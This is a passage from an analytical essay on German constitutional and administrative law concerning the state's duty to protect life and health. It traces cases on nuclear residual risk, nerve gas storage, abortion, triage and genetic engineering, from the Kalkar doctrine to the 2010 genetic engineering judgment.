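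Wyhl shows the same thing from the other political side. In 1983 the Christian Democratic government of Baden-Württemberg, worn down by protest, announced that it would issue no further licences for the plant. Two years later the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the plant's opponents and upheld the licence, but by then the project had lost its political support, and the plant was never built.

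Financial concerns also worked against the "dynamic" protection required by the Kalkar decision. The state had to compensate operators of existing plants for new safety requirements unless it could show that the plant itself posed a considerable danger. Winter reports that authorities therefore avoided drastic and expensive orders unless the operator agreed to them. He notes that many lawyers found it paradoxical to give reactors more protection against new requirements than less dangerous factories had. In 2002, parliament made safety reviews of existing plants compulsory but, because of the cost, did not require operators to bring the plants up to the latest state of science and technology.

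By 2022 lawyers could describe the result as two standards, one for new reactors and one for existing ones. Raetzke (2022), in *Laufzeitverlängerung für Kernkraftwerke*, a legal opinion for Bavaria's environment ministry, argues that two Bavarian reactors from the 1980s met the current state of science and technology "for existing plants". Engineers would now build a new reactor differently and in some respects more safely, but in Raetzke's view this did not put the older ones below the required level. This approach is sensible, since operators cannot rebuild a reactor every time knowledge advances, but it departs from the reading of Kalkar on which the newest knowledge always sets the level of safety.

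### What "practically excluded" meant in numbers

Authorities used safety requirements, rather than a number, to decide which risks were residual. Operators had to ensure the quality of the reactor and its steam pipes, prevent abnormal situations (for example, with a rapid shutdown system), and control a list of accidents that might still occur (for example, with emergency cooling). Winter explains that if a plant met these requirements, the law treated a core melt that released the reactor's radioactive contents as improbable enough to count as residual risk.

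In 1979 the German Risk Study estimated the frequency of a core melt at about one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. The Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit, the country's main reactor safety organisation, carried out the study for the federal government, using the Biblis B reactor as its model. The second phase, in 1989, put the frequency of accidents that the safety systems failed to control at about three in 100,000 per year. Taking into account emergency measures that staff could still use to prevent a melt reduced the estimate to about four in a million.

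These numbers are for one reactor in one year. Lawrence counts 19 nuclear power plants in West Germany at the end of 1985, and the later phase-out law assumed a standard life of 32 years for each, which makes 608 years of operation. The last column of the table applies the Biblis figures to all 608 years. The result is rough because the plants differed.

| Estimate | Core melts per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 608 reactor-years |
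|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1 in 10,000 | About 6 per cent |
| 1989, without emergency measures | 3 in 100,000 | About 2 per cent |
| 1989, with emergency measures | 4 in 1,000,000 | About 0.2 per cent |

The chance of a large release was lower than these figures, because the containment building may hold after a core melt. Even so, most people would probably not describe a 6 per cent chance as "practically excluded", though they might accept the phrase for one in 10,000. The difference comes from adding up the risks of the individual plants, which hardly anybody in the legal system was responsible for doing. Lawrence points out that authorities and courts examined each reactor on its own, while the nuclear share of electricity production rose from about 9 per cent in 1975 to 36 per cent a decade later. The Act gave the authorities some discretion to refuse even a plant that met every condition,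 partly so that they could limit the number of reactors, but a resident's lawsuit concerned a single licence.

The estimated risk of a core melt also fell by a factor of three, or 25 with the emergency measures included, partly through improvements to the plant and partly through better analysis. A core melt was a residual risk at both figures. No court adopted either figure as the threshold, so a resident could not have used the 1979 result to show that Biblis exceeded it.

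After Chernobyl, lawyers and courts accepted that authorities could require measures to reduce residual risk further, but the Federal Administrative Court held that these measures served the general public and that individual neighbours had no legal claim to them. In 1994 parliament went further and required that, for new reactors, even an accident that was already practically excluded must not make drastic protective measures necessary outside the site. Operators thus had to design for events that the law otherwise allowed them to ignore. Nobody built a reactor under this rule, and parliament repealed it in 2002, when it also ended the licensing of new reactors.

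### Brunsbüttel: an attacker is not a rare accident

The phase-out law of 2002 ended deliveries of spent fuel to the reprocessing plants in France and Britain, so it also allowed operators to keep the fuel at their power stations. A neighbour challenged the licence for such a store at Brunsbüttel, on the lower Elbe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he feared that terrorists might crash an airliner into the store or fire on it with heavy weapons.

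The older doctrine treated deliberate attacks as a residual risk. They were not on the list of accidents that a plant had to withstand, so the authority could at most ask for extra measures, and neighbours had no right to those measures. On 10 April 2008 the Federal Administrative Court took a different view (BVerwGE 131, 129). According to Winter, the judges raised protection against such attacks to the level of precaution, which gave neighbours a right to it. Neighbours still had to describe a sufficiently probable course of events.

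The change makes sense because attackers, unlike equipment, choose when and where to strike. Past failures are a fair guide to how often a pump will fail, but an attacker can wait until the back-up is under repair. If the operator strengthens the roof, an attacker may aim at the door, and if the store is the weakest target in the region, it may be attacked next even if it never has been before. A low frequency of recorded attacks is therefore poor evidence that an attack is practically excluded. The authority has to assess what an attacker could do with the means available and whether the building would withstand it. The separate licence condition on outside interference would also have no effect if every attack counted as a residual risk.

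This did not oblige operators to protect against every conceivable attack. A military bombardment could destroy almost any building, and defending against one is more a task for the armed forces than for the owner of a storage facility. The authority kept its discretion over which attacks the protection had to cover, but it had to make that decision properly and could not avoid it by calling the risk residual.

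Writing in 2012, Winter knew of no case in which a neighbour had shown that an attack was sufficiently probable. The Brunsbüttel neighbour succeeded a year later. In June 2013 the higher administrative court of Schleswig-Holstein, to which the federal judges had returned the case, annulled the licence. It found that the authority had not adequately investigated and assessed the effects of an aircraft attack and of an attack with armour-piercing weapons. As at Mülheim-Kärlich, the licence was annulled because the authority had not done enough work to justify its conclusion, and the court did not declare the building unsafe. A court can go little further than this if it leaves the assessment of risk to the executive.

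### The phase-out: parliament changes its mind

While the neighbours at Brunsbüttel wanted more protection than the authority had given them, the operators in the phase-out case complained of too much. The law of 2002 had limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on the 32-year operating life. In December 2010 a new coalition raised these limits by enough for another 12 years of operation on average. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, parliament cancelled the increases on 31 July 2011 and set fixed closing dates for the first time. Eight of the 17 remaining reactors immediately lost their right to produce power.

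E.ON, RWE and companies of the Vattenfall group complained that the law violated their property rights. Nobody had found a new defect in the German reactors after the Fukushima accident, which supported their case. On 6 December 2016 the Bundesverfassungsgericht still upheld most of the law (BVerfGE 143, 246). It held that parliament could respond to the accident by speeding up the phase-out to protect health and the environment, "even without new findings of danger". Parliament could also cancel the 2010 extension without compensation, because the operators had only limited grounds to rely on it.

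The operators did win on two points. The closing dates prevented RWE and Vattenfall from using substantial parts of the electricity allowances they had received in 2002, and the law provided no compensation for investments made in justified reliance on the 2010 extension. The Court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct this. Raetzke recounts that the dispute about money lasted until a settlement in March 2021.

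An authority would not have had the same freedom as parliament. In March 2011 the government had ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months under a section of the Atomic Energy Act that applies only if there is a condition that could endanger life, health or property through radiation. The operators replied that there was no such condition, and Winter thinks this can hardly be refuted. The executive can use that power only if there is a danger, whereas parliament can decide to stop tolerating a risk, provided that it treats the owners fairly.

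Residual risk therefore limits what citizens can demand, but it does not give an operator a permanent right to impose that risk on them. Residents would probably not have won the phase-out in court by invoking the duty to protect, because the Constitutional Court reviews such claims cautiously. Parliament enacted the phase-out because it was free to give residents more protection than the constitution required.

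The legal standard for precaution did not change between December 2010 and July 2011. Whether the science changed is less clear. The government argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent a major accident, nuclear power was questionable in principle. The industry answered with an analysis meant to show that a German reactor would have survived the same conditions. That analysis did not address the wider worry that experts elsewhere had also calculated their risks and been wrong. An accident abroad can be evidence about how reliable such calculations are, even if it is not evidence about a particular reactor in Bavaria.

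Still, that evidence was hardly new, since Chernobyl and the American accident at Three Mile Island had already given reasons for doubt. Winter suspects that approaching Land elections and a public now mostly critical of nuclear power strongly influenced the timing. As he describes it, the new assessment was that the worst accident is so monstrous that it must be ruled out with certainty, which is impossible. The Freiburg judges had come close to this view in 1977, but the higher courts had rejected it as a reading of the Act. In 2011 it prevailed as a political judgement, which required a majority in parliament but no new finding about pressure vessels.

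After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Raetzke argued that parliament was as free to extend the life of reactors as to shorten it, as long as the reactors met the standard of precaution in the Atomic Energy Act. Parliament passed an extension in late 2022, and the last three German reactors ran until mid-April 2023.

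## Chemical weapons, abortion and the minimum of protection the state owes

Neighbours of German reactors could sue under the Atomic Energy Act, which gave them more protection than the constitution required. Where parliament has regulated a danger weakly, or not at all, people can only argue that the state protects them less than Article 2(2) of the Basic Law requires. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore had to work out the minimum level of protection, which it did in disputes about a noisy airport, American nerve gas and abortion. Complainants have very rarely shown that the state fell below it.

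### An airport near Düsseldorf

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Fluglärm* order of 14 January 1981 (BVerfGE 56, 54) dealt with a complaint by people who lived near Düsseldorf-Lohausen airport. Parts of the complaint failed because the residents had missed deadlines or had not gone through the other courts first. The remaining charge was that parliament had done too little as air traffic grew.

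The Court accepted that such a charge was possible, because the duty to revise applied to noise as well as to reactors. The justices considered medical reports on noise and a broad definition of health that includes well-being, but left open how far the right to physical integrity protects health in that broad sense.

Inaction was harder to review. To find a breach, the Court would have had to say that parliament should already have acted, and roughly what it should have done. It held that it could find a breach only if parliament had evidently failed in its duty, a restrained test that German lawyers call evident-breach review (*Evidenzkontrolle*). Parliament easily passed this test because it had enacted a statute on aircraft noise in 1971, and the Bundesregierung's *Fluglärmbericht* (1978) had informed the Bundestag how the authorities were applying it.

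In the order, the Court linked its restraint to cases where interests of the highest importance are not at stake. A lawyer reading this in 1981 could reasonably have expected the Court to check more closely when a danger threatened people's lives.

### Nerve gas at a secret address

The next big case did not meet that expectation. *Chemical Weapons Storage* (BVerfGE 77, 170), an order issued by the Second Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court on 29 October 1987, concerned American chemical weapons in West Germany. The federal government admitted that the United States kept a limited quantity there but would not say where. The complainants lived or worked between 2 and 33 kilometres from suspected depots. They assumed the depots held at least 1,000 tons of the nerve gases sarin and VX, and they feared faulty munitions, careless soldiers and sabotage. They wanted the weapons removed or,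 failing that, better safety measures, disaster plans and a hearing for the people nearby.

The Court was generous to the complainants at first. It accepted a plausible possibility that they lived near a depot, since the location was secret and requiring proof would have shut them out of court altogether. The immediate cause of the risk was an American decision that no German court could review, but this did not defeat their case, because the German authorities still had to see to the necessary safety measures.

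But the Court then held that Parliament and the executive have broad freedom to assess a danger and choose a response, and that they may take competing public and private interests into account. How closely the Court checks them depends on the subject, on whether it can reach a sufficiently certain judgement and on the importance of what is at stake. The complainant must show conclusively that the authorities have taken no protective measures, or that their measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, and most complainants since have failed to do so. A complainant who argues that only one particular measure would be enough must show that too.

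Because the Court made this a condition of admissibility, it rejected the complaints against the government without examining how safe the depots were. It faulted the complainants for not claiming that the hazards were uncontrollable and for being unable to name an incident in which the weapons had endangered anyone. They had also not responded in detail to the government's account of its safety measures. According to that account, experts from several ministries had most recently concluded in December 1983 that storage met the highest requirements.

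This was a lot to ask of people who did not know what was stored or where. The Court's point that they had never claimed that secrecy prevented them from making their case was true but rather ungenerous, since they were complaining about the secrecy. The lack of past incidents was also weak evidence. The Court had accepted in Kalkar that a small probability of a terrible accident triggers the duty to protect, and when the probability is small, years without an accident are to be expected. When the United States removed its chemical weapons in 1990, they came from a depot at Clausen in the Palatinate. Two of the three complaints had placed them elsewhere, near Mannheim and in the Main-Kinzig district.

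The complaint against the Bundestag was admissible, so the Court examined its substance. German law on emissions and dangerous goods applied to the American forces as a minimum standard. The Court read that law strictly, so that if the harm would be as grave as an escape of nerve gas, even a rather remote probability counts as a danger that the operator must avert. But it allowed exceptions for military installations because the defence of the country "justifies the exceptional imposing of a higher degree of risk" on individuals. It also held that Article 2(2) does not cover the effects on the population of lawfully using weapons against an enemy, since the Basic Law itself provides for armed defence.

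So the risk people must tolerate depends partly on the purpose of the activity. In Kalkar, the court had hardly mentioned purpose, because it explained residual risk by the limits of human knowledge. Those limits are the same for a chemical depot whether a company or an army runs it.

The Court also refused the residents a hearing. In Mülheim-Kärlich it had treated public participation in reactor licensing as a form of protection. But it thought stored munitions were a simpler matter than a running reactor, and the armed forces had handled them for decades. A hearing might also have revealed military secrets.

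### What Judge Mahrenholz would have required

The Senate decided by seven votes to one. Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz agreed with part of the ruling but thought one complaint was admissible and justified. No German authority had a plan in case gas escaped from the depots. The Länder are responsible for disaster control, but only the federal government knew the details, and it trusted that the American forces had prepared everything.

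Mahrenholz described how, in an accident, a strong wind could carry a dense cloud of gas towards a city such as Mannheim. The police and other relief forces would get gas masks only after the gas had escaped, and German doctors would have to treat the injured without having prepared for that poison. Joint planning would save time when survival depended on minutes.

He did not think the safety measures at the depots made such plans unnecessary, because people had considered the precautions at Seveso, Chernobyl and the Sandoz warehouse near Basel sufficient until the accidents happened. He also rejected the argument from secrecy. The locations were more or less known, and although secrecy might affect how the authorities planned, it could not excuse them from planning.

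The majority answered that the Länder had general plans for disasters whose cause nobody can know in advance, and that the American forces could name the gas once it had escaped. This answer probably satisfies the Court's own test, because a general plan is a measure and is hard to call completely inadequate. Mahrenholz's view is much more convincing as a judgement about what the state owes people who live beside nerve gas. He wanted the government to share information and let the Länder prepare, which would have required little effort and would not have affected the decision to station the weapons. If the Court's test permits even this omission, the state will very rarely fail it.

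### The second abortion ruling

In 1992 the parliament of reunified Germany passed a single abortion law. It declared an abortion in the first twelve weeks "not illegal" if a doctor performed it after the woman had received counselling. Bavaria and 249 members of the Bundestag asked the Constitutional Court to review the law, and the case went to the Second Senate, where Mahrenholz now presided.

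On 28 May 1993 the Federal Constitutional Court (1993) declared central parts of the law void (BVerfGE 88, 203). It held that the state must take enough legal and practical measures to achieve protection that is effective and, given competing interests, appropriate. The Court called this minimum requirement the prohibition of insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*). As Mosbacher notes, the measures must also rest on carefully established facts and defensible assessments.

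The Court could not be sure which rules would protect unborn life effectively. Under the old law, a woman needed a doctor to certify a recognised reason, such as a grave emergency. Experts agreed that this had protected unborn life badly, but sociologists and counsellors disagreed about whether counselling without such a certificate would work better. The Court let parliament try the new approach, on condition that it observed the effects and improved the law if necessary. The Court also struck down the repeal of the federal statistics on abortion, sensibly, because parliament would need them to observe the law's effects.

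Because protection had to be appropriate, the Court also had to consider the woman's rights to life, physical integrity, dignity and the free development of her personality. It accepted that these rights allow exceptions where continuing the pregnancy would demand more sacrifice than anyone can expect of her. But it held that a woman could not establish such an exception herself, since she would then be judging the lawfulness of her own abortion. Parliament could therefore leave an abortion after counselling unpunished, but could not declare it lawful unless someone the state trusts had found that an exception applied.

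The Court changed the permitted means much more than the aim it had set in 1975. The 1975 majority had insisted on criminal punishment because it distrusted counselling. The Court now let counselling replace punishment during the first twelve weeks, but added that parliament could not disregard criminal law altogether.

The Court then wrote the counselling rules itself, to apply until parliament passed new ones. Counselling had to take place at least three days before the abortion and encourage the woman to continue the pregnancy, but the decision remained hers. The doctor who performed the abortion could not be the counsellor, and counselling centres had to report on their work in writing every year. The order even listed what counsellors had to record about each woman, in a form that did not identify her. This is difficult to reconcile with the broad freedom that the same Senate had granted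 the government over nerve gas. The dissenters of 1975 had feared that judges would take over the choice of means, and here the judges did so in detail. Mahrenholz and Bertold Sommer dissented in part. Parliament adopted an amended law in 1995.

According to the judgment, the state owes a "concept of protection" whose parts have to work together. A counselling rule that looks adequate on paper protects nobody if there are too few counselling centres or if the woman cannot find housing or childcare. Calliess and Täuber (2025) argue similarly in *Die Biodiversitätskrise im Lichte des Verfassungsrechts* that Article 20a obliges parliament to create a binding and coherent concept for protecting species diversity.

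### Where the prohibition came from

The Court took the expression from legal scholarship. German lawyers had long called the principle of proportionality the prohibition of excess (*Übermaßverbot*), because it stops the state from restricting freedom more than it needs to. Gunnar Folke Schuppert, a scholar of public law, used the counterpart term in 1980. Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, a scholar of private law, made it better known in 1984, when he examined how far fundamental rights require the law to protect one private person from another. The judgment cited a handbook chapter by the constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee.

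The terms "prohibition of excessive interference" and "prohibition of insufficient protection" suggest an upper and a lower limit, with parliament free to choose between them. A pedestrian who complains that there is no speed limit has to rely on the prohibition of insufficient protection, but a driver who complains that a limit is excessive does not.

### The test in its present form

The Federal Constitutional Court gave its current version of the test in the Neubauer climate order of 2021, citing its 2016 ruling on compulsory medical treatment. It finds a breach in any of these situations:

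1. The state has taken no precautionary measures whatsoever.
2. Its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for achieving the required goal of protection.
3. Its measures fall significantly short of that goal.

Suppose faulty gas boilers in rented flats kill 200 tenants a year with carbon monoxide, which people cannot see or smell. The table shows what would probably happen if a tenant complained about each of five possible responses by the state. All the figures are invented.

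| What parliament does | Deaths per year afterwards | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | Breach, because there are no measures |
| Requires smoke alarms | 200 | Breach, because smoke alarms do not detect carbon monoxide |
| Requires landlords to inspect boilers once every 30 years | 190 | Breach, because the measure is completely inadequate |
| Requires yearly inspections but exempts old boilers | 110 | Open, because the law may fall significantly short |
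| Requires yearly inspections of all boilers | 20 | No breach |

In the last case, a tenant might show that carbon monoxide alarms would save most of the remaining 20 people at a modest price. The tenant would still lose, because the Court does not check whether the protection is the best possible, and parliament may decide that inspections are enough.

The exemption for old boilers is the difficult case because the result depends on the goal. The law has nearly halved the number of deaths, which is enough if the goal is to reduce them, but 110 a year is a failure if the goal is to practically exclude such deaths, as in Kalkar. Kalkar took that goal from the Atomic Energy Act, and the law on boilers does not contain it. The Court refers to the *required* goal, so parliament presumably cannot justify a weak law by setting a modest goal. It is much less clear how the Court finds the required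 goal when no statute or treaty supplies one, and this may decide a close case.

### Is the 1993 standard stricter?

According to Mosbacher, the Court has two standards. The original one is evident-breach review, in which the Court asks whether the protection is obviously hopeless. The stricter one, which the Court has used only occasionally, is the prohibition of insufficient protection. Mosbacher calls it defensibility review (*Vertretbarkeitskontrolle*), a term from the Court's 1979 judgment on employees' seats on company boards. Under this standard, the Court also asks whether parliament investigated the facts and weighed the competing interests in a way that a reasonable person could defend.

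The difference between the two standards would matter if parliament had exempted the old boilers because a landlords' association claimed they were safer, and nobody had checked. A court limited to evident breaches would see that deaths had fallen from 200 to 110 and might well let the law stand. A court that applied the 1993 standard could object that parliament had to check the claim before it decided, without having to say how many deaths are too many. Judges are much better placed to assess whether parliament checked than to set an acceptable number of deaths, as the successful lawsuits over nuclear licences had already shown.

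The other view is that the two standards have merged. The present test keeps the 1987 wording but also covers measures that fall *significantly short*, which should include laws that are poor but not completely inadequate. The Court had adopted this addition by 1995, in a ruling on seafarers employed on German ships, and it can be read as bringing the 1993 minimum into the general test.

If the two standards did merge, little of the 1993 standard's strictness survived. The climate order states the test in a paragraph that cites the chemical weapons ruling but not the 1993 judgment, and that does not mention careful fact-finding. Mosbacher's description of two standards fits the Court's reasoning in 1993 better than it fits most of its later reasoning. The present test is probably somewhat stricter than the one under which the neighbours of the nerve gas depots lost, and much milder than the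 one the Court applied to parliament over abortion.

The certainty of the harm explains more of the difference in scrutiny than the rank of the threatened interest, which was life in both cases. Every abortion ends the unborn life that the Court wanted to protect, while the gas might never have escaped. In 1987 the Court said that its scrutiny depends partly on how certain a judgement it can reach. But the certainty of the harm has little to do with whether parliament examined the facts carefully, and there is no good reason to demand less care when the facts are harder to establish.

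### Does the prohibition add anything to proportionality?

Soon after the 1993 judgment, the constitutional lawyer Karl-Eberhard Hain argued that the new prohibition of insufficient protection was superfluous. If the state requires landlords to undergo inspections, for example, proportionality forbids it to require more than it needs to protect tenants, and the new prohibition forbids it to require fewer. On this view, both rules lead to the same number of inspections, so a court that has applied one doesn't need to apply the other.

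This holds only if the goal is fixed. Proportionality normally tests a measure against the goal parliament has chosen. The prohibition of insufficient protection tests it against the minimum the constitution requires, and parliament may aim higher. Suppose the constitution requires an inspection every two years. Parliament can choose yearly inspections to save more lives, and a challenge by landlords will fail if less frequent inspections would save fewer lives and the extra burden is reasonable. A challenge by tenants who demand monthly inspections will also fail. Johannes Dietlein and Canaris were among the scholars who rejected Hain's view.

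In some cases the state could also protect people without restricting anybody, for example by paying for a flood barrier. An owner's right against excessive interference does not help there, because there is no interference.

These objections do not rule out a more modest claim. Deciding whether protection is appropriate involves weighing one person's safety against another's freedom, which is also the last step of a proportionality test. Mosbacher therefore finds an element of proportionality in the prohibition and names several scholars, including Calliess and Dietlein, who would openly apply a proportionality test to the duty to protect. He adds that parliament has more discretion here than when it justifies an interference with a right. Applying the test openly would at least make the Court explain why a cheap and effective measure was missing, a question Mahrenholz would have liked put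 to the government in 1987.

### Two cases that succeeded

For a long time, arguments based on the duty to protect life and health rarely succeeded outside abortion law. The first important success came on 26 July 2016, in BVerfGE 142, 313. The case concerned a seriously ill woman with a psychosis and a court-appointed legal representative. She had breast cancer, did not understand that she needed treatment and refused it.

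The law allowed doctors to treat such a patient against her will, under strict conditions, but only if a court had approved her confinement in a closed institution. This woman was too weak to leave her bed, so there was no ground for confining her and nobody could lawfully treat her, although a patient who could still walk could have been treated.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which found a breach of Article 2(2). The state may not leave people without any protection if they cannot form a free will about their treatment, face serious harm to their health and could receive help at a reasonable risk. Anyone who can decide freely may still refuse treatment, even if they will die without it. The Court told parliament to close the gap without delay and extended the existing rule to these patients in the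 meantime. Parliament changed the law in 2017.

The second success came during the coronavirus pandemic. People with severe disabilities feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care beds ran out, and no statute regulated how doctors should choose between patients. Guidelines from medical associations said that disability was no reason to refuse a bed, but they treated frailty and certain other illnesses as signs of a poor chance of survival. A doctor under great pressure could easily confuse these with disability.

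In its order of 16 December 2021 (BVerfGE 160, 79), the Court held that parliament had violated its duty by doing nothing. It relied mainly on Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, under which nobody may be disadvantaged because of a disability. The right to life made the duty more pressing, since a wrong decision would be fatal. Parliament had to act without delay but could choose the means, for instance by setting criteria in a statute or requiring a second doctor to take part in the decision.

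Both cases fell under the first part of the test, because the law did not protect the people at risk at all. The Court therefore did not have to calculate how much protection would be enough before finding that parliament must close the gap. It could also identify the group in danger, and it did not have to settle a scientific dispute about whether a technology was harmful. In 2016 the remedy already existed and only had to be extended to more patients. In 2021 the complainants could also rely on a specific constitutional ban on discrimination, which someone who fears harm from a new technology usually cannot.

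A weak law would have been harder to challenge than no law. If a statute on intensive care had existed in 2020 and only warned doctors vaguely against bias, the complainants would have had to show that it was manifestly unsuitable or fell significantly short, with little evidence about how doctors would actually choose. Parliament can thus avoid the clearest kind of breach by passing any law at all, and the test gives it less reason to make that law effective.

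After the triage case, parliament passed a statute in late 2022 that made the patient's current, short-term chance of survival decisive. Doctors complained that it interfered with their professional freedom, and in September 2025 the Court declared the rules void because the Basic Law gave the Länder, not the federation, the power to make them.

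## Genetic engineering: may a new technology start before there is a law for it

Two years after the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints of people living near the nerve gas depots, a lower court, Hesse's higher administrative court in Kassel, stopped a pharmaceutical plant on the basis of the duty to protect. It held that parliament had never decided whether Germany should use genetic engineering at all, and that nobody could build such a plant until it did. The court therefore did not need to find the plant unsafe.

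### Hoechst's insulin plant

The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically modified bacteria. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* describes a $40 million project in three stages. Hoechst would grow the biomass, extract proinsulin (the precursor of insulin) from it and then produce the insulin. Hoechst had just received permission for the second stage when the authority reversed itself. The company's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called this "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

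The authority had no statute written specifically for genetic engineering. *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues, 1993), a report for the Bundestag, explains why. Safety guidelines had existed since 1978, but they bound only state institutions. The research ministry considered a law that would also cover private firms but dropped the idea in 1981. In 1987 a commission of inquiry recommended binding safety rules, which industry and scientists at first opposed.

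Private plants therefore went through the general licensing procedure of the federal act on air pollution and other emissions, which parliament had passed in 1974 with smoke and noise in mind. The licensing offices consulted an expert commission at the federal health office on biological safety. In a parliamentary question published in 1990, the Greens used Hoechst's plant as their main example when they complained that this commission had repeatedly acted as the highest authority, although nobody had defined its powers in licensing.

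On 6 November 1989 the Kassel judges ruled for a group of citizens who had sued (8 TH 685/89). According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, Hoechst had to stop construction immediately. The court said that plants using genetic engineering "may not be constructed and operated" until parliament specifically allowed the technology.

### From the duty to protect to a building stop

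The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The state must protect life and health from harm that others cause, including private companies.
2. Parliament must make the essential decisions about a technology that affects these rights so deeply, as the Federal Constitutional Court had held for nuclear power.
3. Genetic engineering is a technology of this kind.
4. Parliament had made no such decision, because neither the emissions act nor any other statute expressly permitted the use of genetic engineering.
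5. Until parliament did so, nobody could build or run a plant.

The fifth step is the hardest to defend. The first four show at most that parliament had failed to do its job, and it does not obviously follow that Hoechst had to stop work. The essential-matters doctrine normally restrains the executive, but Hoechst, a private company, needed no statute to act.

A licence obliges the neighbours to tolerate the plant, so it arguably restricts their fundamental rights, and the state needs a statute to do that. Murswiek had discussed this idea at length in 1985, treating state permission for private harm as a restriction for the same reason. But the emissions act was a statute, so the neighbours also had to show that it was too general a basis for licensing a genetic engineering plant. They had a reasonable case, since the Atomic Energy Act at least classed plutonium as a fuel, while the emissions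 act had dealt with a different kind of harm.

The Münster judges in the Kalkar case had also doubted whether parliament had really decided the matter, but there was a statute on nuclear plants, which they had to refer to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Kassel judges found no applicable statute, so they had nothing to refer and stopped the plant themselves. The regional court thus had more power over the technology than it would have had if there had been a questionable statute.

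### The presumption of freedom

Two Tübingen lawyers, Wolfgang Graf Vitzthum and Tatjana Geddert-Steinacher, made the main objection. Their *Der Zweck im Gentechnikrecht* (1990) describes the classic liberal arrangement as freedom for researchers and companies under safety controls, where the legislature limits that freedom but does not grant it. In a later opinion for the Bundestag, they argued that the Kassel court had reversed this arrangement. The constitution guarantees freedom of occupation and of research, so the burden is on the state to justify a ban, not on Hoechst to justify making insulin.

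The objection is strong. The Kassel judges wanted to defend parliament's responsibility, but they imposed a complete ban that no parliament had voted for. Their rule would also be hard to apply to the next invention. If a dye works switches to a new catalyst, nobody expects the Bundestag to debate it first. A court would have to decide which inventions are important enough to need a statute, and decide early, when it knows least about them.

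Gerd Winter, the historian of the nuclear cases, and colleagues defended the order in a second opinion for the Bundestag. In their view, people no longer accept technical progress as something that happens outside the law, and society should release a new technology only by a common decision. The court had made this clear because its order was so radical.

Winter's reply works best for technologies whose first use cannot be reversed. If parliament debates modified rapeseed only after the pollen has spread, it can no longer choose to prevent the spread. A bacterium in a closed steel tank is different because the operator can normally shut the plant down. Gloede and colleagues' account of the scientific dispute shows that most of the fears at the time were about releases. One school estimated the risk of a modified organism by adding up the risks of its parts. The other replied that a gene's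 effect depends on the genes around it, so the combination might do something that nobody could predict from the parts. Even the second school hardly regarded closed systems as uncontrollable if they used descendants of a well-studied laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

The Kassel judges therefore applied the strictest possible rule to one of the less worrying uses of the technology. Gloede and colleagues suspect that this is partly why neither courts nor scholars had followed the order in its full severity by 1993. They found its assessment of risk one-sided and not differentiated enough, though they credited it with openly raising the conflict between precaution and freedom.

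The neighbours would probably have lost under the Federal Constitutional Court's test of 1987. A licensing procedure, an expert commission and a set of guidelines are protective measures, and it would have been hard to call them completely inadequate for insulin production. The government had also sent a genetic engineering bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, on 11 August 1989, and the bill reached the Bundestag three days after the order.

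### The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990

The order still had a large practical effect. Industry and scientists had resisted a statute for years but now needed one quickly. The European Community added to the pressure with two directives on genetic engineering in April 1990. Parliament completed the Genetic Engineering Act on 11 May 1990, about six months after the Kassel order, and the Act took effect that July.

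The Act distinguishes work in closed facilities from the deliberate release of modified organisms and the sale of products containing them. Operators must assess the risks beforehand and take the precautions that the state of science and technology requires. The Act sorts work in closed facilities into four safety levels by risk. The table shows what an operator starting work in a new facility had to do under the original version.

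| Purpose | Safety level 1 | Safety levels 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Notify the authority three months before starting | Obtain a licence |
| Commercial production | Obtain a licence, with a public hearing only if emissions law requires one | Obtain a licence after a public hearing |

Parliament made the express decision that the Kassel judges had required, and companies could no longer build a plant without permission under the new Act. But the Act kept the liberal presumption by giving applicants who meet the conditions a right to the licence, so the authority needs a reason to refuse. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, left the authority some discretion to refuse.

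Section 1 of the Act, another disputed part of the compromise, sets two purposes, which are to protect people and the environment and to create a legal framework for promoting the technology. Environmental groups wanted parliament to delete the second, arguing that nobody had ever thought of writing the promotion of the car industry into traffic law. Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher defended it as a signal of acceptance and a check on overly restrictive licensing. It made less difference than either side expected, because legal writers soon agreed that protection comes first.

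### The judgment of 2010

Twenty years later, the government of Saxony-Anhalt made the opposite complaint, that amendments of 2004 and 2008 treated farmers, seed producers and researchers too harshly. It asked the Federal Constitutional Court for an abstract review. The Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) (BVerfGE 128, 1) upheld every provision the government had challenged.

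A farmer who wants to grow modified maize, for example, must notify a federal office at least three months before sowing. The office enters the plant, its modified traits and the location of the field in a public online register, but gives the farmer's name only to people with a justified interest. The farmer must also, as far as possible, keep the maize from spreading. If pollen still reaches an organic neighbour's field and the neighbour can no longer sell the harvest as organic, the farmer may owe compensation even after following every rule of good practice. If the pollen could have come from several growers, the neighbour can hold any of them liable for the whole loss.

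Saxony-Anhalt argued that the register would lead vandals to the fields. The Court agreed that publishing the data seriously interfered with the farmers' rights, but noted that people had been destroying genetically modified crops before the register existed. It also treated informing the public as a legitimate purpose, even if the information prevents no harm.

A more basic objection was that the authorities had already assessed these crops before approving them for sale, so there was no risk left for the extra duties to reduce. The Court answered that an approval is a forecast and cannot exclude unforeseen harm to health or the environment. It accepted that the duty of precaution begins earlier than the police-law power to avert a danger, because knowledge of the long-term effects was incomplete and released organisms may be impossible to recover. *GMOs and German Constitutional Law* (2010),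 a post on the American legal blog Legal Planet, quotes the Court's explanation that genetic engineering affects "the elementary structures of life" and concludes that the Court seems to regard these crops as an unfinished experiment.

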